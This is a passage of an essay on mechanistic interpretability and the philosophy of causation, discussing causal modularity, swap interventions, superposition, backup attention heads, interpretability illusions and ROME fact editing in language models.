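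In one thought experiment, a child solves the puzzle with pairs of shapes and faces. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, they should also succeed with arrows, provided they can tell "up" from "down", because only the first step involves the new material. If the child fails, we should conclude that the supposed "same" was at best "same shape" or "same expression". A translation that works like a lookup table gives us no reason to expect success with arrows, since it has no entry for them.

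A 2025 study by Huang and others has been cited as evidence that the idea works for language models. The study used only linear translations and found that locating a model's causal variables helped to predict its behaviour on changed versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price falls between two numbers might be given the same question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the model succeeded when it processed the new input with the algorithm it already had.

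The test has to use inputs of a new *kind*, because a fresh sample of the old kind is too easy. In the experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the shapes were random lists of numbers, so almost every test input was new, yet translations for untrained networks still scored above 80%. The flexible translations that made two different algorithms look equally good also passed on fresh data. Sutter and colleagues say they don't know why their translations generalize this well.

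A harder test on the largest language model used one set of names to train the translation and a completely different set to measure its accuracy. Even a flexible translation now failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the flexible translation was still perfect and the linear one scored reasonably high. The paper's general discussion describes the failure more broadly, but its detailed results show it only in the untrained model.

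Testing with new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, which the ordinary score could not do. It did not exclude non-linear codes, since the flexible translation still passed in the model that had learned the task. However, the test covered only one model size and one algorithm, and it does not show whether new names would also distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained model.

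## What independence between parts do these tests assume?

A swap tests B2 only if it changes B2 and leaves B1 alone. The small network makes this easy, because its third and fourth hidden units receive nothing from the first pair. If copying them had also changed B1, either variable could have caused the new answer.

The swap relies on *causal modularity*, which means that each mechanism in a system can be changed without changing the others. Philosophers of mind use a similar term, *propositional modularity*, for the claim that beliefs and desires are separate, meaningful states, each of which can be active on one occasion and idle on another. The arithmetic of a neural network satisfies causal modularity automatically, but according to a well-known argument from 1990, some networks lack propositional modularity.

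### Changing one mechanism at a time

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward expect any correct causal model to be modular. A causal model can be written as a list of equations, one for each variable that has causes in the model. If each equation describes a separate mechanism, an intervention on one variable replaces that variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. For example, fixing B2 in the pair-comparing algorithm doesn't change B1's comparison.

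In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) use modularity to defend the *causal Markov condition*. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. Once we know B1 and B2, for instance, we can learn nothing more about the answer from the four shapes. Hausman and Woodward argue that anyone who thinks we can use causes to manipulate their effects is already committed to this condition.

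Cartwright (2001) disagrees in *Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail*. She counts Hausman, Woodward, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several economists among those who think modularity is universal, and sets out to show that there can be causes without it.

A kitchen scale illustrates the kind of system that causes trouble. Suppose one spring drives both its gram pointer and its ounce pointer. The load causes both readings, but a repairer who fits a stiffer spring to change how the gram pointer responds will also change how the ounce pointer responds.

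A defender of modularity can reply that the repairer chose the wrong intervention. Holding the gram pointer still with a finger sets its reading and leaves the ounce pointer free to move. If the manufacturer had welded the pointers together, the finger would stop both, but then it would be doubtful that the scale had two mechanisms. The reply works for the scale, but it risks turning modularity into a rule for counting mechanisms, and no device could break such a rule.

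The published exchange was mostly about the link between modularity and the Markov condition. Cartwright's comments on the 1999 paper, which she reprinted in a later book, are titled *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2009). In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward admit that she exposed gaps in their argument, rebuild its central part, and question her claim that the condition typically fails when causes act probabilistically. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they add that a system that violated the condition would also violate other expectations we have of causes, such as that correlations do not arise spontaneously.

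According to *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006), Hausman and Woodward's argument is still invalid, partly because it states modularity in terms of independence between pairs of variables. Pairwise independence can be misleading because variables that are independent in pairs may still be dependent as a group. If four shapes are each a circle or a square at random, knowing one shape doesn't help us predict whether the number of squares is even, but knowing all four lets us work it out.

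If Cartwright is right, a part of a system can be a cause even if nobody can change it separately. An experimenter would then need some other way to find out what the part does.

### Why a network's arithmetic passes

In the low-level mechanism, a separate line of the program computes each activation. We can replace the line for the first hidden unit with "h1 = 5". The program then computes h2, h3 and h4 from the inputs as before, and the second layer applies its usual rule to the values it receives. We know this from reading the program, without running an experiment.

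A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, so editing a weight to change how the model processes the third word also changes how it processes the others. In this respect the shared weights are like the scale's spring, whereas overwriting an activation at the third word is like holding one pointer with a finger.

Modular arithmetic also doesn't guarantee that a high-level variable changes alone. The high-level variables in the small network are independent because each has its own group of units, and the units are independent. After training, two variables usually share units, so changing a shared unit can change both.

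### A circuit with no part for the second pair

Geiger and colleagues' second circuit, with D1 and D2, shows how the two levels can differ. It gives the right answer on every input, although no part of it records whether the second pair matches. D1 covers only the first pair, and D2, which the answer copies, records only whether both pairs have the same relation.

The recoding from the previous section supplies the missing variable, since B1 is D1 and B2 is true when D1 and D2 agree. The table shows what happens to both descriptions when the input is 1, 1, 0, 0, which makes both pairs match.

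| Change | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | True | True | True | Same |
| Overwrite D1 with "false" | False | True | False | False | Same |
| Overwrite D2 with "false" | True | False | True | False | Different |
| Set B1 alone to "false" | False | False | False | True | Different |

D1 and D2 are modular because we can overwrite either one without changing the rule the other follows. But overwriting D1 changes both B1 and B2, so the answer stays the same. Overwriting D2 with "false" makes B2 false here, but if both pairs had been mismatched, the same overwrite would have made B2 true.

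To make B2 false for every input, we have to change D2's rule to "true if the first pair differs". To make B1 false, as before, we have to fix D1 at "false" and change D2's rule to "true if the second pair differs".

These recipes interfere with each other. Suppose we want both B1 and B2 to be false, so that the algorithm answers "same relation". If we apply the recipe for B1 and then the one for B2, D2 ends up with the rule "true if the first pair differs". On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, that makes D2 false, and the circuit wrongly answers "different relation". In the opposite order, the recipe for B1 erases the one for B2, and the answer is wrong again. To get the right answer, we have to choose the second change based on the first and fix D2 at "true".

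Geiger and colleagues build this bookkeeping into their definition, which requires translated interventions to obey the same laws as ordinary ones, so that changes to two different variables give the same result in either order. B1 and B2 are then modular, but only because of how the recipes are written. The recipe for B1 even includes its own comparison of the last two shapes, one of the steps the experiment was supposed to find in the circuit.

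Does the circuit represent whether the second pair matches? Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for representation: something in the system must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. They suggest that a circuit like this can meet the first two if we identify the representation with the operation that would set B2, rather than with any part. The second looks doubtful for B2, because the answer is a copy of D2 and no later step compares D2 with D1. They also allow that we might not want to explain an agent's success this way if the agent solved the puzzle as the second circuit does.

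### Alice's two reasons

The case for propositional modularity starts from ordinary explanations of what people do. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) gives the example of Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both there. People ordinarily assume that either desire alone, or both together, could have caused her to go, and that there is a fact about which did.

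So far, Alice is like Davidson's student, who had two reasons to ask a question and acted on one. But Ramsey and colleagues add that if Alice had not wanted to see her assistant, her idle desire to send e-mail might have become active and led her to go to the office anyway. In their similar example about beliefs, Inspector Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying about having stayed at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, but he may have used only one of these facts.

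Propositional modularity also implies that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This is a slight exaggeration, since he would presumably also forget that the refrigerator contains something besides food.

Alice's backup desire makes her case hard to test, as two tiny networks show. Let e be 1 if she wants to send e-mail and r be 1 if she wants to see her assistant, and let both be 0 otherwise. The first network computes

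u = ReLU(r), w = ReLU(e − r), output = u + w.

An output of 1 means Alice goes. The unit w is the backup, which switches on only if she wants to send e-mail and doesn't want to see her assistant. The second network is the same, but with e and r swapped, so seeing the assistant is the backup. In the table, Alice starts with both desires.

| Change | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
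| Remove the desire to send e-mail | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the desire to see the assistant | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the desire to send e-mail and hold w at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove the desire to see the assistant and hold w at 0 | 0 | 1 |

For every combination of desires, the two networks give the same output. To find out which desire was active, we have to hold the backup, w, at 0, the value it had when both desires were present, much as Woodward holds fixed that Billy did not throw his rock. The test shows that the assistant was the reason in the first network and the e-mail was the reason in the second. The test depends on causal modularity, because w has to stay at 0 while its own causes change.

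### Sixteen sentences in four hidden units

Ramsey and colleagues argue that some networks contain nothing that such a test could find. They built a network with sixteen inputs, four hidden units and one output, and trained it to judge sixteen sentences about animals. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". The first eight inputs encoded the animal and the other eight encoded the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

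Ramsey and colleagues compare Network A with an older kind of memory model, in which each fact has its own node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one fact by deleting its node, and can check whether a search reached that node. In Network A, every judgement uses many of the 73 weights and biases (constants that units add to their totals), and each weight or bias contributes to many judgements. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular sentence helped to cause an output.

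They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and they could not identify any part of the difference as the new belief. This comparison is weaker than it looks because training usually starts from random weights, and two networks with different starting weights can end up very different even if they learn the same sentences.

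Another doubt concerns the sixteen sentences, which all follow from one rule: mammals have fur, paws, fleas and legs, fish have scales, fins and gills, and neither kind has what belongs to the other. The input codes make this rule easy to learn. The third digit is 1 only for fish, and the last eight digits contain two 1s for a fish property and at least four for a mammal property. (The code for eggs contains three.) A network could therefore answer every question by computing whether the animal is a fish and whether the property is a fish property, then checking whether the two results agree, just as the shape network compares its two pairs.

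That would also explain why Network A correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though neither sentence was in its training set. If it works like this, it has no separate part for "Dogs have fur" for the same reason that a calculator has none for "7 × 8 = 56". It would still have separate high-level variables, though not one per sentence, and a swap test could show whether it has them.

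Ramsey and colleagues also argue that networks that store "Dogs have fur" share no feature we could describe in terms of weights and units, whereas common sense treats everyone who believes it as belonging to one psychological kind. This is multiple realizability again, and it counts against the existence of beliefs only if the shared feature has to appear in the low-level description.

They conclude that if networks of this sort turn out to be the best account of human memory, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, does not exist. They take no position on whether the networks are the best account.

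### Does a belief need a part of its own?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. The network has no separate, identifiable part that represents any one proposition.
2. Therefore, the representation of a particular proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role in the network's computation.
3. Common sense says that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
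4. Therefore, if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, common-sense psychology is false.

She denies that the second step follows from the first. A representation spread over many units can still affect what the network does. She also denies that a cause recognized by one science must be a natural unit in the science below it. For example, geneticists can say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if its chemical structure has no special significance in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, because the disease has a very local cause, a change to a single base in the DNA, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

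Egan's view, which she calls *minimalism*, is that common sense treats beliefs and desires as internal causes of behaviour without assuming anything about how they are built. Children explain people's behaviour competently by the age of six or seven, though there is no evidence that they have theories about the structure of the mind. Minimalism does rule out some systems. If Martian scientists moved a robot's limbs by remote control, the robot's own beliefs would not cause its behaviour, however human it seemed.

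This means we don't need to find a separate part for each belief, but we still need to find a difference between acting on one desire and acting on another. High-level facts cannot differ unless low-level facts do, so something inside Alice must be different when she goes for the e-mail than when she goes to see her assistant, just as the two tiny networks differ in their wiring. Without such a difference, nothing inside her would make it true that one desire was active and the other idle.

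### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Van Gelder (1993), in *Not The Mind's New Science?*, accepts that such networks contain no beliefs but rejects the conclusion that beliefs do not exist. He draws on Gilbert Ryle and Daniel Dennett, neither of whom thought of beliefs as inner causes. For Ryle, to believe something is to tend to act in a wide range of ways that fit it. For Dennett, a belief is an abstract state that we attribute to a whole system to predict what it will do. If either is right, looking for beliefs among the hidden units was a mistake, and failing to find them there is evidence about what beliefs are.

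Van Gelder admits that this view has a drawback. If beliefs are not inner states, some mental things are not brain processes. Cognitive science would then study only part of the mind, as research on factories covers only part of an economy.

Egan objects that the view doesn't fit how people talk. When we say that a woman quit smoking because she believed it was harming her health, "because" seems to mean what it means when we say that a fire started because the wiring was overloaded. In Alice's case, the two tiny networks behave identically whichever desires they are given, but her reason for going is to see her assistant in one and to send e-mail in the other. An account based only on behaviour has to treat the networks alike, so it can attribute desires to Alice but can't identify which of them she acted on.

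### Active and idle in the same units

The most direct reply is Forster and Saidel's *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994). They attack an assumption they find in the original argument, that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. Their counterexample, as Egan describes it, is a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over several units.

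We can also build a counterexample from Alice's first network by storing her desires in two shared units,

p = (e − r)/√2 and q = (e + r)/√2.

Each unit now encodes part of both desires. The next layer can still compute r as (q − p)/√2 and e − r as √2 × p, so the values of u and w and every row of the table are unchanged. When Alice has both desires, the same two units encode both, yet only the desire to see her assistant is active.

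One network with shared storage but without shared activity is enough to refute the assumption that the first implies the second. This network does so even though, as a critic could point out, u and w separate the desires again, so the parts that have separate effects are not the ones that share the storage.

Showing that such a network is possible doesn't show that Network A is one. Ramsey and colleagues anticipated this. A word processor may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, but someone who knows the system can still erase only that sentence. They concede that a network might contain a hidden code of this kind and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on their critics.

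The rotations in the previous section partly meet that burden. They revealed variables in trained networks that no group of single units matched, and the swaps then changed those variables separately. But these variables recorded facts about the current input, such as whether two shapes match, and an activation pattern disappears as soon as the input changes. Ramsey and colleagues insist that beliefs last. Most people, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials.

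They consider whether a lasting belief could be a network's disposition to produce a certain pattern when it receives the sentence. They reject this because the same weights underlie all such dispositions, and they see no way to say that one disposition helped to produce a given output while another did not.

That objection is strong against treating the weights as a store of separate beliefs, but weaker against explaining a single output. A lasting belief can affect the output only by affecting the activations during a run. As Ramsey and colleagues point out, a layer has only one activation pattern at a time, but one pattern can hold several variables. In the small network, the pattern 1, 0, 0, 1 records a mismatch in each pair, and an experimenter can remove either mismatch without changing the other.

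## Where do trained networks lack that independence?

Geiger and colleagues chose the small network's weights by hand, so we can remove one mismatch and keep the other. Training only adjusts weights until the outputs fit the examples, so there is little reason to expect a trained network to have a separate part for each variable. Features can share neurons, and one component can make up for the loss of another. An experimenter can force activations into states that no input produces, and an edit to one stored fact can change others. Any of these can lead the experimenter to a wrong conclusion about what caused an output.

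### Three features in two neurons

When two neurons stored the two gaps in a rotated code, each neuron carried part of both gaps, but a rotation separated them because their directions were at right angles. In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has neurons. If three features share two neurons, no rotation can separate them, because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other.

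Suppose the neurons p and q store three features along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature has a strength between 0 and 1, and the activations are the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The next layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applying ReLU.

| State | p and q | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 |
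|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 together | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Feature 1 alone, after erasing direction 2 | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| Activations forced by an experimenter | 1, 1.73 | 1, 1, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the other readings are negative and ReLU sets them to zero, so the code works perfectly. It fails when two features occur together, which does little harm if this is rare.

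In the third row, feature 2 is absent, but erasing its direction lowers the reading of feature 1 from 1 to 0.75. If the network answers "Yes" only when that reading is above 0.8, the erasure changes the answer, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that feature 2 had helped to cause the "Yes".

The last row shows that we can add feature 2 without disturbing feature 1, but only by setting activations that no input can produce. The activation p equals 1 only when feature 1 is at full strength and the other features are absent, and q is then 0.

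Connectionists knew in the 1980s that single neurons often play several roles. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and others, 2022) as a reason why researchers can't simply list a model's features as they can list its neurons. Méloux and colleagues point out that the standard swap test assumes separate variables have separate activations, which may not be true in real networks.

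An experiment on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, shows what can happen when researchers test one part at a time. In a task like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi, a sentence introduces Mary and John, then says that John gave some milk to somebody. The model should continue with "Mary". It can do so using the position of the repeated name, "John", which comes second in the original pair. The model has twelve layers, each with twelve *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*.

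In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) searched for a direction that carried the name's position. In the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0), swaps along the best direction gave the predicted name about 70% of the time. When they searched each head in that layer separately, every score was 0%. Even the two most important heads together scored below 20%. Someone who tested only single heads would conclude that none of them helps carry the name's position.

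A score of 0% means that the swaps never produced the predicted name, but the heads may still have influenced its probability. The experiment shows that one variable can be spread over many parts, but it doesn't measure how many other variables share those parts.

### A cause with a backup

Two heads in the same network can overdetermine an output, as the match and the lightning did with the fire, because they are separate components and an experimenter can delete either one without deleting the other. A feature and its realizer don't overdetermine an output, because nobody can remove the feature while keeping the realizer.

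Two parts of a network can also be related by *preemption*, in which one causes the effect and the other would have caused it otherwise. For example, Suzy broke the window, but Billy would have thrown a rock if she hadn't. In overdetermination both causes act, whereas in preemption only one does. In both cases, the effect still occurs when one cause is removed, so a simple deletion test misses a real cause. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most causal methods in interpretability rely on this kind of counterfactual test and therefore systematically miss such causes.

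A small change to Alice's first network makes its backup respond to deletion. The backup now depends on the unit u instead of directly on her desire to see her assistant, so that w = ReLU(e − u). With both desires present, u is 1 and w is 0, as before. If we delete u by setting it to 0, w rises to 1 and Alice still goes to the office, so we again have to hold w at 0 to see that u mattered.

GPT-2 small seems to contain something similar. Three heads called *name movers* copy "Mary" to the end of the text. Before computing probabilities for the next word, the model gives each possible word a number called a *logit*. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit for "Mary" normally exceeds the one for "John" by 2.57, and that deleting all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the name movers have little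 effect on the model's answer.

Kevin Wang and others, who mapped this part of the model in 2022, had identified eight backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues deleted these together with the original three, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. They also ran the test we ran on Alice. After deleting the name movers, they held the outputs of the heads their method had identified as backups at their values from the undamaged run. The margin then fell sharply.

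The method deletes each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much larger the effect is the second time. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model and 50% for guessing. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, lowered the figure to about 40%, so the backups responded specifically to the loss of the name movers. The ranking still falls well short of isolating the backups, because only 8 of the 141 candidates were documented backups and some other heads ranked above them.

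Backups also mean that the last event in a chain of causes can fail to depend on the first. Mueller uses an example from Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Deleting a name mover likewise causes a backup to act, and the backup preserves the answer, but the network would have given the same answer without the deletion.

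Researchers who keep only components that change the final output can therefore miss intermediate steps in an explanation. In one map of how a small Pythia model continues numbered lists, a feature that promotes the next number appeared in layer 3 with nothing feeding into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the next word and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, and then for increasing sequences.

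### Does the backup switch on?

Compensation also occurs when models complete facts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance both by how much the layer's own output added to the logit of the model's answer and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

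The fall should be at least as large as the layer's own contribution, because replacing the layer's output can also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller. In one example, layer 20 contributed more than before when the output of attention layer 18 was replaced. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model was trained without dropout, a procedure that randomly switches off parts of a network, so training with missing parts can't explain the effect.

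They also found that some later layers, which normally lowered the answer's logit, lowered it less after the deletion. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this, without any backup having to switch on. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts a third of whatever the head adds, for a total of 2. Deleting the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3, which makes it look as if another component replaced part of the loss.

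A deletion tests only one strength of the signal, so it can't distinguish these accounts. A switch should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a *counterweight* should respond in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. They set these neurons to their normal value, a neutral value and the value for the opposite verdict. They fitted a straight line to the response of each of 81 later neurons or directions, then used the lines to predict responses at intermediate strengths.

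Of the 81, 68 responded reliably. Of those, 52 acted as counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new strengths, depending on the model. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

This changes the causal explanation as well as the mechanism, because a counterweight affects every ordinary run by opposing the answer, whereas Billy contributed nothing to the broken window. The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in the cases tested. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied four models and selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may be different elsewhere. On either account, the effect of deleting a component understates what the component was doing.

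### States that no input produces

In the earlier example of the pair-comparison network, the state 1, 1 in the first two hidden units would count as "the first pair matches". If we set the units to 1, 1 on the input 0, 0, 0, 0, the algorithm's output is "same relation", but the network's second hidden layer becomes 2, 0, 2, 0 and its output is 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, the output for a mismatch. We might conclude that the network doesn't use B1, although every swap between real inputs shows that it does.

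Geiger and colleagues leave such states out of the translation. This is harder in a trained network, because copying values that do occur can still produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both occur, but copying one coordinate between them can give (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that enough swaps will produce new states unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common kinds of intervention moved the activations of real models away from their natural range.

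Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In one of their examples, a small network assigns inputs to class A or class B, and an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to the activations for two B inputs. Both answers change to A, so the answers alone don't show that the changes happen differently. One goes through a unit that also responds to real A inputs, and the other goes through a unit that no real input activates.

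### A direction that only seems to carry the answer

Makelov and colleagues describe a related problem for methods that search for directions. Their example has one input x, three hidden units h1, h2 and h3, and one output. The hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and their outgoing weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is always x. Only h3 passes the input to the output. The outgoing weight of h1 is 0, so the information it carries has no effect, and h2 could affect the output but is always 0.

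| Run | h1, h2 and h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base with h1 from the source | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Base with h2 from the source | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Base with h3 from the source | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base with the direction midway between h1 and h2 from the source | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Copying h1 or h2 alone doesn't change the output, but copying the direction midway between them changes it exactly as copying h3 does. Copying this direction activates h2 with information from h1. This leads to the false conclusion that the network carries its input along this direction.

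Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Each layer contains an *MLP*, which works like the hidden layers of the small network. Earlier work had not identified the MLP in layer 8 as significant in the name task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in this MLP that seemed to carry the name's position, and another in the residual stream after the same layer. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects and wording. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

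| What they copied | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part they do not read | 0% | 13.9% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, "do not read" means the rest of the model can't respond at all. Its 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect. For the residual stream, the phrase covers only the three name movers, which is why the figure there isn't 0%.

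Removing the unread part of the MLP direction eliminates most of the direction's effect, even though that part does nothing by itself. Copying the entire MLP slightly increased the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't have stored anything about names.

Wu and colleagues, who include the method's developers, reject the label "illusion". They argue that these are facts about how networks distribute information, and that good directions also fail the test with the unread part removed. In the toy network, they remove that part from the direction of h3, which clearly carries the input, and the swap then gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

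That figure depends on the length of the remaining direction. Wu and colleagues leave it shortened and state that restoring it to full length would make the loss larger. With these numbers, restoring it removes the loss, and the output is 5 again. But the test still doesn't work, because the misleading direction then passes too. Only one direction in the toy network affects its output, so removing whatever doesn't affect the output from either direction leaves the same result. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this example, since a rotation can exchange the roles of the two directions. They think the distinction is real in a language model, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

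The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. The MLP swap changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three components with effects like this one would together change the prediction.

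The swap of the whole MLP seems to me the most important result for explaining a particular output. It uses activations that the MLP really produces, and it doesn't move the answer in the predicted direction. Wu and colleagues may be right that the special direction reveals something the network could do, but that doesn't show what the network did when it printed "Mary".

We can't solve the problem by forbidding unnatural states. We could identify Alice's main reason only by deleting it and holding her backup at 0, which created a state that her network never enters by itself. Grant and colleagues likewise conclude that the harm from unnatural states depends on what the experimenter claims. They also trained translations to keep altered activations close to natural ones. In an artificial task, this cut a measure of the distance between them from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. The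 training lowers the risk of activating silent parts but, as they acknowledge, doesn't eliminate it.

### Rewriting one fact

A model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" seems to have stored a fact. In 2022, Kevin Meng and others introduced ROME, a method that rewrites such facts by changing one weight matrix in an MLP. For every input activation vector x, the edit adds (b · x)a to the MLP's output. The vector a pushes the model towards the new answer, such as "Rome", and the number b · x determines how strongly.

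The same edit applies to every input, so it can't be confined to one sentence. Suppose x has only two numbers, and the three questions below produce the activations shown. We want the edit to have strength 1 for the first and last questions, which are about the tower, and 0 for the second, which is about the other landmark.

| Question | x | Strength with b = (1, 0) | Strength with b = (1, −0.75) |
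|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Where is another landmark? | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Where is the tower built for the 1889 exhibition? | 0, 1 | 0 | −0.75 |

The first edit moves the answer about the other landmark part of the way to Rome and leaves the answer to the indirect question about the tower unchanged. The second leaves the answer about the landmark unchanged but moves the answer to the indirect question away from Rome. No choice of b gives all three desired strengths, because there are three requirements and only two numbers to choose. ROME reduces the problem by choosing the edit that disturbs typical activations least. A real layer has many more dimensions, but it may also have to store many more facts.

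Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its *ripple effects*. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model should also say that a visitor could walk from it to the Colosseum. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 studies by Roi Cohen and others and by Zexuan Zhong and others, which found that editing one fact often fails to change related facts as common sense requires. An edit can therefore succeed on the sentence it targets without giving the model anything like a changed belief about the tower.

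A successful edit also doesn't show where the model stored the fact. In 2023, Peter Hase and others found that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on their misleading directions. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, they approximated ROME's edits by intervening along single directions in the MLP. When they removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later layers, the increase in the new answer's probability fell below 0.001 for every intervention.

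Such an edit can work by opening a new route to "Rome", whether or not the old route to "Paris" went through the same layer. So we can't infer that a layer held the fact just because changing that layer changed the answer. Facts may still have locations, and the edited layer may have contributed to the original answer in some cases.

Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed single facts, but Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's team trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. A direction found this way may only force one answer. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the comparison with ROME, because ROME's edits come from a different procedure.

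### Where parts do come apart

The residual-stream direction for the name's position is a good example of a variable that researchers can change on its own. Swapping it changed the predicted name 74.8% of the time, and most of its effect remained after removing the part that the name movers don't read. Makelov and colleagues separately calculated which direction would most strongly shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a similarity of 0.78, where identical directions score 1 and random ones typically score about 0.03. The direction that carries the position information is therefore close to the one the name movers use, which was not the case in the MLP.

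The swap may have succeeded because of its location. Every later component receives its information about the end-of-sentence position through the residual stream, so no earlier component can bypass a swap there. Mueller calls such a place a causal bottleneck and sees no reason to expect one at the level of single neurons or heads. The whole stream is a very coarse unit, but a direction within it can evidently be specific enough to carry one variable.

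Damage to one part of a network also doesn't always affect many others. In the examples McGrath and colleagues describe, one later attention layer compensated for the deleted one, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. They conclude that layers in their model are fairly loosely coupled in what they contribute to the answer, but caution that later layers might still have used features that the deleted layer normally supplies.

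Researchers can make a network's parts more independent by including swaps in training, as Sutter and colleagues did with the networks whose algorithms they chose in advance. Researchers can use this method to give a network variables they have already thought of, but they can't use it to find out which variables an ordinary language model has learned without swaps.

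## Do the features found by interpretability tools explain outputs?

The swap experiments start from a proposed algorithm, but for most of what a language model does, nobody has one to propose. Researchers can instead train a *sparse autoencoder* on a network's activations to get a long list of candidate features, then investigate what each one stands for and what it does.

### Learning a dictionary of features

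A sparse autoencoder is a small network of its own. It takes the activations x of one layer, converts them into a much longer list of numbers z, and tries to rebuild x from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

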